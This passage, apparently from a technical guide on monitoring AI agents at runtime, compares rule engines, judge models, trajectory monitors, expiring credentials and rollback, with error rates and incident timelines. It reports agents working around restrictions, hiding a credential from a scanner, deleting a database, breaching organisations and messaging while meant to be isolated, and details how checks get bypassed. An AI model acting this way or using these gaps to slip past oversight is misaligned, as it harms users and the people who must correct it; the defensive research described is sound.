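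| Typical missed detection | An action that no rule anticipated | An action that resembles something the user approved | A harmful action that finishes before the monitor reads it |
| Typical false alarm | A harmless call that matches a rule | A legitimate call that the request does not mention | An unusual but legitimate way of doing the task |

### Rules over tool calls

Developers often state an agent's limits in a text file that the model reads at the start of a task. The model might not follow these limits, and the file provides no way to detect violations. Separate software can detect them by checking each tool call against the limits.

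*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without software that enforced their limits. It reports that agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs with a neutral instruction file and no enforcement. In another run, the enforcement software blocked and logged seven attempts by an agent to make a forbidden deletion, and none of them reached the service the agent was trying to change. The numbers are small and the study's own analysis reached no verdict, but this run shows that enforcement can block a forbidden action and also record the attempt.

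Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. This one is for an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to make a transfer, a rule can have the software check whether the recipient is a family member. If not, the software holds the transfer until the user approves it. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a preset action or have a language model reconsider the step.

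A programmer has to write the function that recognises family members. If the function compares only first names, and the user has a son called Bob, the rule will also let through a payment to a new employee called Bob.

AgentSpec tested its rules on 25 types of risky programming request, with 30 requests of each type. It reports that the agent tried to run code 422 times and that the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. The rules flagged none of the 58 attempts in two categories, because the agent's code did not contain the requested fault. They flagged 91% of the attempts in the other categories. The researchers then examined the flagged programs and allowed 58 as harmless, so about one in six flags was a false alarm.

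The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the 91% is weak evidence of how well the rules work on risks that nobody has described. In a separate test on simulated household robots, the rules stopped every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 59% to 54%.

AgentSpec allows any action that no rule covers. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, reverse that default:

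**a call runs only if no "forbid" rule matches it and at least one "allow" rule does**

Blocking by default protects against actions that nobody anticipated, but someone has to list everything the task needs. In Progent, a language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, the first rules allow only a search for that email. When the agent finds that Alice asked for a summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service, the model proposes letting the agent read other emails and post to Slack.

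A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the calls allowed by the old and new rules. If the new rules allow no additional calls, they take effect at once. Otherwise, they need approval. This check helps against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The planted text might mislead the model into proposing permission to forward the user's inbox, but the solver will identify this as a new permission.

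Progent cut the success rate of such attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a public test. Shi and colleagues approved every new permission automatically in this test, to represent a careless user. Only 6% of the rule changes needed approval, so asking a person each time would have caused few interruptions.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write Progent's rules by hand, and that the automatic updates depend on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver reveals every new permission but cannot determine whether the user would want it. Progent also cannot stop harm done entirely through permitted calls. For example, if an agent has permission to buy a printer, an attacker may still persuade it to choose the attacker's product.

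### A model that judges each action

A second language model can compare each proposed call with the user's request before the call runs. It has to distinguish identical operations that have different authorisation. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests this with 40 scenarios, each under four authorisations. Three of the systems judged both cases correctly in 4, 20 and 23 of 24 linked pairs, so a developer cannot assume that every model makes this distinction reliably.

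ScopeJudge provides the most detailed measurements. Its test set contains 4,897 tool calls from 100 runs by agents doing security testing. The most direct way to finish the tasks crossed a limit stated in the request. Five professional penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, labelled every call. By majority vote, 7.7% of the calls were violations.

Caldwell and colleagues tested eight judge models with five amounts of context. The table gives the results for GLM-5.2, which agreed most closely with the experts. Recall is the share of violations that the judge caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

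| What the judge received with the proposed call | Recall | Precision | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| General policy only | 0% | 0% | $0.79 |
| Policy and user's request | 79% | 40% | $1.38 |
| Policy, request and earlier calls | 87% | 50% | $3.22 |
| Policy, request, earlier calls and summaries of their results | 86% | 51% | $4.81 |
| Policy and the full record, including the agent's reasoning | 86% | 53% | $6.01 |

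Giving the judge the request made the largest difference, and including the earlier calls also helped. Further context nearly doubled the cost but brought little improvement. In the first row, the general policy required the judge to enforce the user's instruction, but the judge did not receive it, so the zero does not mean that fixed rules are useless. Task-specific rules, as in Progent, would have contained some of the missing information.

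To measure agreement with the experts, the researchers calculated the same F1 score as in the robot-arm tests, from precision *P* and recall *R*:

**F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)**

GLM-5.2, the best judge, scored 0.66 with the full record. The five experts were unanimous on 88% of the calls, and they averaged 0.78 when each was scored against the majority of the other four. GLM-5.2 was noticeably worse than a typical expert, though even a perfect copy of one expert would have scored below 1.

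An average run had 49 calls, of which about four were violations. Given the request and earlier calls, GLM-5.2 would flag six or seven calls per run, half of them correctly, at a cost of about 16 cents. It would miss about one violation every two runs. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the policy and request, caught 94% of violations, so it would miss one every four or five runs. It would also flag about nine calls per run, most of them false alarms. In ordinary work, where violations are rarer, a larger share of either model's alarms would be false.

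These figures come from one type of work, with a single trial of each arrangement. The researchers also did not test whether an attacker could deceive the judge. That risk matters when choosing how much context to give the judge, because tool results can contain text that an attacker wrote.

### Error rates for Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has put a similar judge into wide use in Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's approval with an automatic check. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, while runs launched through the non-interactive command still started in manual mode.

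The check has two stages. First, a model gives a quick yes-or-no answer, tending to block uncertain actions. If it blocks an action, the same model checks it again, reasoning step by step. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by agents its staff used, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

The second stage also allowed some dangerous actions that the fast first stage had caught. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with both. With so few actions, the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

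In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The judge can make the same mistake when the user approved a similar action earlier in the session.

Miss rates vary widely across later tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study with paid testers and a set of artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests to manage computer infrastructure.

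| Test of auto mode | Size | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 actions | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere | 1,000 actions | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 commands | 11% |
| Apollo's artificial attacks, after improvements to the check | not given | 7% |
| Ambiguous infrastructure requests, independent test | 128 scenarios | 81% |

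The tests used different versions of the check, so the rates are not directly comparable. Their order still makes sense, because an attempt to send passwords to a stranger is suspicious whatever the user asked for, whereas judging an ambiguous request requires inferring what the user meant. According to Machine Heart, many of the risky changes in the independent test were also file edits that bypassed the judge. Anthropic's design allows edits inside the project folder without a check because the user can normally undo them, but the ability to undo an edit is a weak safeguard if the file controls a live system.

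For many users, the relevant comparison is how well they would catch dangerous commands themselves. In the study with paid testers, Anthropic replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the earlier evidence on alarm fatigue.

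The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer responsible for a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When every step is permitted

Suppose a rule requires approval for any payment over $500, and an agent pays a $2,000 invoice in five instalments of $400. Each payment passes the check, but the agent has spent four times the limit without approval. A rule that adds up the payments to each recipient would stop the second instalment, when the total reaches $800, but an engineer has to think of split payments before writing it.

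Other combinations are harder to foresee. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, describe an agent that arranges medical evacuation flights for an army. An aircraft with a protective medical marking may not carry anything unrelated to its medical purpose. The agent makes four calls:

| Call | Why it passes by itself | What a monitor must remember |
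|---|---|---|
| Request the protective marking | The flight is a medical evacuation | The aircraft now has the marking |
| Plan a route across the front line | A protected flight may cross | The route leaves friendly airspace |
| Change the cargo list | The cargo field still contains an acceptable entry | The free-text description now mentions ammunition |
| Cross the front line | The aircraft has its marking and a planned route | All three earlier facts |

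A marked medical aircraft is now carrying ammunition across the front line. The monitor has to refuse the fourth call, but it can't detect the problem from that call alone. The compliance test by Tuan and Sanyal would also approve all four steps, unless the agent's recorded state included the aircraft's marking and the meaning of the cargo description.

Kekatos and colleagues use separate monitors for location, the order of events and the meaning of text, and combine their verdicts. Before each call runs, the system tries it on a copy of its model of the situation, so a refused call changes nothing. In simulation, the combined monitors stopped every attack with no observed false alarms. When one monitor was removed, a substantial share of attacks succeeded. About four in five runs with a refused call still reached an acceptable outcome.

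They argue that rules applied to single calls, such as those of AgentSpec and Progent, cannot detect violations of this kind. This is true of most such rules, though a condition in AgentSpec can take the agent's earlier steps as input. The more basic difficulty is that someone has to translate each obligation into a precise test beforehand, which their own system also requires.

### Monitors that read the whole trajectory

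A trajectory is the sequence of an agent's observations, reasoning and actions in one task. A trajectory monitor is usually a language model that reads this record and judges what the agent's actions are leading to. It can detect suspicious combinations of actions that no rule describes. OpenAI says the question is now "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic. The monitor received everything the agent had read and done, including its written reasoning. It sent more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. The remaining 0.1% of traffic came mainly from custom or local installations that the system did not cover.

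The 99.9% figure is the share of traffic the monitor read, not the share of violations it caught. A 30-minute delay also gives an agent that takes a step every 10 seconds time for another 180 steps. That delay is acceptable for finding a pattern of bad behaviour across many runs, or for stopping an agent that is slowly moving outside its limits, but it would have been too long to prevent a coding agent from deleting a database in nine seconds, as one did.

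OpenAI was testing a model designed to work alone for long periods, and paused access after the model repeatedly worked around restrictions. By July, it had added a monitor that reads the agent's trajectory as it develops. If the agent appears to be bypassing a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can inspect the record and let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

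OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. It observed no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after restoring limited access.

This is useful evidence that the monitor recognises known problems, but there are several reasons for caution:

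- OpenAI reconstructed the situations imperfectly, and the model did not always repeat the same misbehaviour.
- The situations came from failures that OpenAI had already found, so they say little about failures that nobody noticed.
- OpenAI designed the safeguards, ran the test and judged the severity of the misses itself. It published no miss rate, false alarm rate or detection delay.

The severity ratings also depend on how much weight luck is given. In one of the missed cases, the agent issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on a shared computing system, but the command timed out before it took effect. A user with important work running there might not consider the attempt minor.

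A monitor that reads the record more often processes more tokens but can detect a departure sooner. In the earlier example of a 500-step run, a monitor that rereads everything after every step processes about 128 million tokens, roughly as many as the agent. Rereading every 20 steps reduces this to 6.6 million, but a departure can then continue for 20 steps, or more than three minutes at 10 seconds a step, before the monitor reads about it.

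A developer can avoid most of this compromise by combining detectors. Rules and a per-action judge can hold back a payment or deletion before it happens, while the trajectory monitor checks the record less often. A sensitive call can also trigger the monitor to check the whole record immediately.

### When the monitor resembles the agent

Some readers of OpenAI's March account objected that the company was using its latest model to monitor the same model. If that model began to deceive its operators, it might not report its own behaviour. Monitoring could also fail without deception. Two models with similar training may both interpret "clean up" to include deleting shared files, so the monitor would approve the agent's mistake.

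An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system accepted the concern but replied that using the most capable models as monitors still made sense on balance, because the main problem OpenAI saw was agents that were too eager to complete a task. OpenAI had found no evidence of other motives, such as self-preservation. It also ran several monitors, including older models, on every trajectory. He said the company needed to measure whether models would cover for each other.

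A second monitor helps less if it shares faults with the first, as with a vehicle's monitor and controller. If the main monitor misses 10% of violations and a second monitor using an older model misses 20%, 2% of violations get past both when their errors are independent. If half of the main monitor's misses come from a blind spot that the older model shares, 6% get past both.

A smaller model may not be independent of the agent it judges, because developers often train small models to imitate their large ones. A model from another company is more likely to have different faults. In ScopeJudge, GLM-5.2 scored best and came from a different developer than the agents it judged, but this does not show that independence caused the result. Two of the other judges had also produced some of the runs in the test set, and Caldwell and colleagues did not measure whether those two were more lenient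 towards their own calls.

Another objection was that OpenAI had checked the monitor with an easy test. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, and found others, but employees can report only what they notice. An agent that is trying to avoid detection would be harder to catch. The researcher answered that an agent would first have to plan its evasion, and that the plan would currently be visible in its written reasoning. He also called deliberate attempts to defeat the monitor a high priority.

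### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which can reveal a plan before they act on it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In one of the cases from July 2026, an agent disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and stated this purpose both in its reasoning and to the user.

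This openness is a property of particular models, so developers have to test for it again when they change the training. The OpenAI researcher said the company's models seemed unable to control what their reasoning revealed. He also said OpenAI wanted to train models to disguise their reasoning, to test how well its monitors would work on them.

An agent's text can also mislead a monitor. The judge in Anthropic's auto mode receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because an agent might write a persuasive but false justification, such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the judge did worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When it gave the judge only the tool calls, the judge missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

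ScopeJudge reports F1 scores for seven of its judges with summarised results and with the full record, which includes the agent's reasoning. The full record raised the score for four judges and lowered it for three, mostly by small amounts. It also gave the judges complete results instead of summaries, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reasoning.

These findings are compatible because the monitors detect different things. An agent's reasoning helps to reveal what it is planning, but is poor evidence of what the user authorised. A judge may still block an action proposed by an agent that hides its intentions, and the reasoning may reveal a harmful plan behind actions that look harmless. Anthropic therefore regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

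A developer can let an agent's written reasoning raise an alarm but never cancel one. If the agent writes that it intends to avoid a check, the monitor should pause the run. If the agent writes that the user has approved a deletion, the monitor should check the user's own messages for that approval.

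## Detection and response when nobody is watching an agent

A trajectory monitor can pause an agent's run or alert its user, but an alert at three in the morning may go unread until someone starts work. Until then, software has to do whatever a pilot, driver or controller would do after an alarm.

Monitoring in aviation and robotics mostly relies on four assumptions that are all weaker for software agents: the monitor receives every relevant action, the system approaches its limits gradually, a safe fallback exists, and the system does not change its behaviour in response to the monitor.

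### How long incidents in 2026 went unnoticed

The table gives the known dates for four departures by agents that AI developers were running.

| Incident | Start | First known detection | Who reported it | Containment or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August, when OpenAI learned of it | OpenAI | OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access |
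| Intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face | The attack ended on 13 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and moved to contain them |
| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models | April | By 30 July | Anthropic | Anthropic disclosed the breaches three to four months after the earliest |
| Departure during an OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models |

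The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers the Anthropic case, and Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers the September case. Some of the intervals end with containment and others with disclosure, so they can't be used to rank the developers.

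The four incidents show that detection can take weeks. OpenAI learned of the access to the Medicare portal at least 44 days after it happened. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. At least three of the four incidents happened during a developer's own tests or training, when there was no customer waiting for a result who might have noticed something odd.

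METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. A monitor that counted messages between the agents could have raised an alarm at the first one. It would have needed to receive a record of the messages, but not a model of normal behaviour or any judgement about what the messages meant.

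### Which actions a monitor receives

A control can only evaluate actions that pass through the point where it is installed. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) measured how much controls miss for this reason. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool, a direct network connection, or a program that keeps running after the call that started it ends.

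Their method compares a control's own log with records from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles files, processes and network connections:

1. An analysis of the control's source code predicts which of the 15 paths it can check.
2. The researchers install the control in one of eight arrangements and send it an action that it must refuse. The test continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal.
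3. A real harness replays a fixed set of 15 actions. No language model takes part, so every run is the same.
4. A separate sensor records what the kernel observes.
5. A program compares the two records. An action is "checked" if the control evaluated it, "prevented" if something outside the control's rules blocked it, and "bypassed" if it took effect with no evaluation.

The table groups the results by where the control sits. A gateway is a program that relays requests between the harness and its tools.

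| Position of the control | Calls to remote tools | Calls to local tools | Direct network connections | File writes, new processes and use of credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Same gateway, direct connections blocked | Checked | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed |
| Gateway for all tools, direct connections blocked | Checked | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
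| Inside the harness | Checked | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| In the kernel | Bypassed | Bypassed | One of two checked | Checked |

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The harness's own permission checks, run together with a gateway, evaluated all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. The kernel-level control checked seven of those eight and none of the tool calls. Together, the two setups would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but the researchers ran them separately.

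According to Toyoda and colleagues, five of the 15 paths bypass every control outside the kernel, so adding a second gateway would not block them. Most of the products they classified are gateways or work inside the harness.

A kernel record also contains much less information about an action. It can show that a program opened a customer file, but not which tool call caused it or what the user had asked for. A kernel-level monitor can therefore detect access to a forbidden file, but it can't determine whether an action was within the user's request. An operator can use the monitor to find actions missing from the harness's log and treat each one as an alarm.

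The 15 test actions cover only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis of the designs. "Checked" means only that the control evaluated the action, and a badly written rule could still have allowed it.

An agent's log can be incomplete even for actions that pass through the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of existing agent logs, which rarely recorded approvals and never recorded timestamps. Without timestamps, an investigator cannot work out the detection delay.

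The user's constraints can also disappear from the conversation, because many harnesses replace its older parts with a summary when it grows too long. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints the user had set. A monitor that reads the shortened conversation may have no record that the user said "don't contact the customer". The harness should store the user's constraints separately and pass them to the monitor in full.

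Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record whenever information moves between the conversation, the agent's memory and the outside world. Each record would include a code calculated from the previous record, so that anyone checking the log could detect a deleted or altered entry. The log must be stored where the agent cannot change it.

### Limits that an agent crosses in one step

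A drone flying towards its geofence gets steadily closer to it, which gives the monitor time to react. Some of an agent's limits work the same way. Suppose an agent may export at most 10,000 customer records, and it exports 100 a second. If the monitor checks the total every five seconds and needs one second to withdraw access, the agent can export 600 more records before it stops:

**margin = rate × total delay**

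The monitor therefore has to react at 9,400 records. The agent stops once its access is withdrawn, but withdrawing access can take much longer than a second. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) points out that a 60-second delay in revoking access lets a fast system make about 6,000 unauthorised calls. With that delay and the same five-second checks, the monitor would have to react at 3,500 records.

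An agent can cross many other limits without gradually approaching them. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to free disk space on a database system. It finds a backup folder named "active", misinterprets the name, and deletes the folder's contents. These were the database's only current restore points, so there is nothing to roll back to. The agent had permission to run the command, and no measurement would have shown it getting closer to the limit beforehand.

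Such actions have to be checked before they take effect. In He and Yu's system, each proposed change goes to a panel of models from different families, which can read the system's state but cannot alter it. A separate component makes the change only if enough of the models approve. In tests based on 500 invented scenarios, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single model. The median delay was between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds, depending on the level of risk.

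A delay of a few seconds is acceptable before deleting a backup but would be a nuisance before every file read. The 0.3% figure excludes scenarios whose safety was ambiguous. Claude Code's automatic check performed worst on ambiguous requests, so the panel would probably miss more in practice.

### Agents that respond to the monitor

A monitor can change how a software agent behaves, whereas a slip detector does not change how a worn wheel slips. When the monitor refuses a tool call, the agent receives the refusal as the call's result and uses it to choose its next action. It may then try another way of completing the task, even if it is not trying to avoid the monitor.

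An agent that keeps trying can get past even a good monitor. Suppose a monitor blocks 95% of forbidden actions, and an agent makes ten different attempts. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the harness pauses the run after the third refusal, the chance falls to about 14%. Both figures could be higher in practice, because the agent can learn from each refusal what the monitor blocks. A harness should therefore count refusals across the whole run.

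There is little evidence on how agents adapt. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. This is strong reason not to assume that an agent will ignore the system that evaluates it. Toyoda and colleagues know of only one published test in which attackers adapted to a monitor that enforces written rules. The monitor, Progent, withstood the attack, but the test used a single attack template.

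If a developer calibrates a threshold on unmonitored runs, the monitor's error rates may also change in use, because agents may behave differently once it starts blocking their actions. The developer can test for this by running the same tasks with the monitor only recording, then with it blocking, and comparing what the agents do.

### Why a paused agent may still act

Pausing seems to be the safest automatic response, because a person can resume the run if the alarm was false. This works only if the pause stops every action.

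Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls of six agent frameworks. In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, the pause held the action awaiting approval while another action requested in the same step went ahead. For example, a model might request a refund, which needs a person's approval, and an email telling the customer that the refund is on its way. If the person then rejects the refund, the customer has already received the email.

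Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, LangGraph. All 577 actions due to run in parallel with the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 actions scheduled for later did. A developer can therefore avoid the problem in this framework by never running other actions in the same step as one that needs approval.

Whether the problem occurs depends on how the model groups its actions. In tests designed to make it possible, live models triggered it in 215 of 1,200 runs. In ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the problem did not occur.

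Cancelling a run was also unreliable. In each of the six frameworks, at least one kind of tool could complete its action after the harness had reported the run as cancelled. Khan compared them with Temporal, a system for running long jobs that also uses heartbeats to deliver cancellations to the program doing the work. A task that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and stopped, while the same task without heartbeats completed its action.

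Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. The gate holds actions from paused runs and refuses actions from cancelled ones. It added about a millisecond to each change and blocked every violation found in the tests. It can stop only actions that reach it, so an operator also needs to measure its coverage, as guardscope does.

Work that an agent has sent to another computer is harder to stop. In an example from Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), an agent places a job in another company's queue. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's access token and confirms that its process has ended, but the queued job can still run because the other company had already accepted it.

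One proposal is that a shutdown should end in one of three verdicts: no further actions can occur under the agent's authority, further actions can still occur, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. Under this proposal, the first verdict requires a block at every service that could still act and an account of every job in transit. If the evidence is insufficient, a timeout is not grounds for concluding that no further actions can occur.

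If a service cannot list its outstanding work, block it or let it expire, an outside observer cannot tell whether the service has nothing left to do or still has a delayed action, just as an observer cannot tell whether a silent machine has failed or is only slow. The operator can avoid this problem by checking, before the agent starts, that each service the agent will use can do at least one of the following: list outstanding work, block it or let it expire.

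### Permissions that expire unless something renews them

When a permission expires, the service refuses the agent's next request. This doesn't require a stop command, which could be lost or arrive late. A spacecraft's command-loss timer is also triggered by a lack of communication, but it starts attempts to restore contact instead of withdrawing authority.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, applies this to a parent agent that delegates work to sub-agents:

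1. The parent produces a signed heartbeat every 10 seconds.
2. Each sub-agent attaches a recent heartbeat to its requests.
3. The service receiving a request checks the signature and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age.
4. If someone shuts down the parent, the last heartbeat soon becomes too old, and the service refuses all the sub-agents.

The longest time a sub-agent can keep working after the shutdown is:

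**maximum age of a heartbeat + heartbeat interval + clock error**

Deochake puts this at 40 seconds with the recommended settings. Ordinary access tokens typically last 15 to 60 minutes. The table shows how much an agent that takes a step every 10 seconds and a program that makes 100 calls a second could each do in these times.

| Time until access ends | Steps by the agent | Calls by the program |
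|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 4 | 4,000 |
| 15 minutes | 90 | 90,000 |
| 60 minutes | 360 | 360,000 |

The short limit helps greatly with the agent, but 4,000 calls could still empty a database. A rate limit on the permission would reduce the damage further.

False alarms happen here too, because a network fault can lose heartbeats and lock out healthy sub-agents. Deochake reports that spare heartbeats, grace periods and multiple delivery routes reduced wrongful refusals to 0.01% even with extreme message loss. But a longer grace period gives a stopped agent more time, so the operator has to include that period in the time budget.

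A parent agent that has exceeded its authority can keep sending heartbeats on time, so the method does not detect misbehaviour. Someone or something else has to notice the problem and shut the parent down.

The issuer could extend the agent's permission by two minutes each time the monitor finishes reading the agent's latest steps and finds no problem. If the monitor crashes, the permission expires, so a crashed monitor no longer looks the same as one that has found no problems. However, every monitor failure also stops the agent.

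How long a permission should last depends on what it allows. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) sets each permission's maximum duration by dividing a constant by the permission's weight. With a constant of 60 minutes, an agent can hold permission to read (weight 1) for 60 minutes and permission to write (weight 3) for 20. The issuer withdraws the permission when the time is up, whatever the agent does. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also requires that a permission passed to a sub-agent not outlast the parent's.

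A time limit only roughly matches how long an agent needs a permission. *Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes ending a permission when the subtask that required it ends. For example, a coding agent that needs to change a second file gets access to that file only for that subtask. This restricts the agent more closely than a time limit does, but the software has to recognise correctly when a subtask is complete.

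Short-lived permissions also cause problems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a token can expire during a job or remain valid after the job is done. If people have to renew permissions too often, they tire of the requests and grant broad approvals to avoid them.

Few systems withdraw permissions in these ways. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 72 dealt with authority. Those 72 included methods for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for revoking them during use or letting them expire.

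### Revoking access when an agent takes a decoy

A monitor can also revoke an agent's credentials as soon as it detects a clear violation. The use of a decoy credential signals such a violation, because no legitimate task requires it.

In an experiment described in *Optional Traps* (2026), three agents used a decoy 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving it. The system revoked each agent's access when it first used the decoy and refused their next 58 requests, some of which were further attempts to use the decoy several minutes later. Other agents kept working.

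In another test, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the decoy, used it, and lost its access too. The alarm correctly identified an agent using a credential it had not been given, but stopping that agent also stopped useful work. The numbers are too small to estimate how often this would happen. A decoy also does not detect an agent that misuses the access it already has.

### Rolling back an agent's work

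Revoking an agent's access prevents further harm but does not undo what the agent has already done. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can return an agent to an earlier point in its task. The system saves the conversation and the files in the agent's workspace before each of the model's decisions. When the agent judges that it can make no further progress, it chooses one of these checkpoints. The system then restores the conversation and files together and adds a short note on what went wrong.

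In one test, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of images, including six deliberately damaged ones that it had to leave unchanged. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that continued from that point could not recreate them exactly. One that started over recovered the files but lost its repairs, and still failed after 26 attempts. AgentRewind let the agent return to the moment before cataloguing, keep its repairs and complete the task.

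Across 82 engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8% with GPT-5.4. The researchers then removed one part at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Restoring the agent's conversation but not its files was worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the agent was then working from a record that no longer matched its files.

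The benefit was smaller on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. Zhuang and colleagues adapted the first set of tasks from five existing benchmarks, using a language-model agent to write the instructions and checks. Many steps in those tasks are hard to undo by ordinary means, which may explain part of the difference.

AgentRewind also depends on something else to detect the problem. In the main tests, an automatic checker reported which requirement the agent had failed to meet each time it submitted its work. Without such a checker, an unattended agent might continue from a mistake and never ask to go back.

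The system cannot undo a network request or a change made by an outside service. If an agent has sent an email or a payment, restoring its files only removes its record of having done so, and the agent may then do it again. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that an agent repeated an action it had already completed in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

In *ACRFence*'s payment example, the restored agent creates a new reference number, so the receiving system treats the second payment as a separate one. The harness can prevent this by keeping a list of completed outside actions and preserving that list through a rollback. It should also assign the reference number itself, so that a repeated payment carries the same number and the receiving system can reject it.

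The model's server may also need restoring, because it often stores calculations from earlier text to save time. In research cited by Shah and Kathrotia, stored calculations from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the text itself was gone. Rebuilding the stored data corrected every case.

### When stopping does more harm than finishing

Suppose an online shop has 12,000 customer accounts, each with a credit balance in dollars. The shop is changing to software that stores balances in cents. An agent closes the checkout at 02:00 and begins converting the balances at 100 accounts a minute. It should finish at 04:00, then switch to the new software and reopen the checkout.

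At 03:00 a monitor raises an alarm because the agent has read staff records unrelated to the job. By then the agent has converted 6,000 accounts. The engineer on duty starts work at 08:00, and each hour with the checkout closed costs $2,000. The table compares the possible automatic responses, counting costs from 03:00.

| Response | Checkout reopens | Cost of closure | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
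| Stop the agent and keep the checkout closed | After 08:00 | At least $10,000 | The engineer has to work out which accounts have changed |
| Stop the agent and reopen with the old software | 03:00 | None | Half the customers have 100 times too much credit |
| Restore the 02:00 backup, which takes 90 minutes | 04:30 | $3,000 | Repeating the job costs another $4,000 |
| Let the agent finish | 04:00 | $2,000 | Whatever caused the alarm may continue for an hour |
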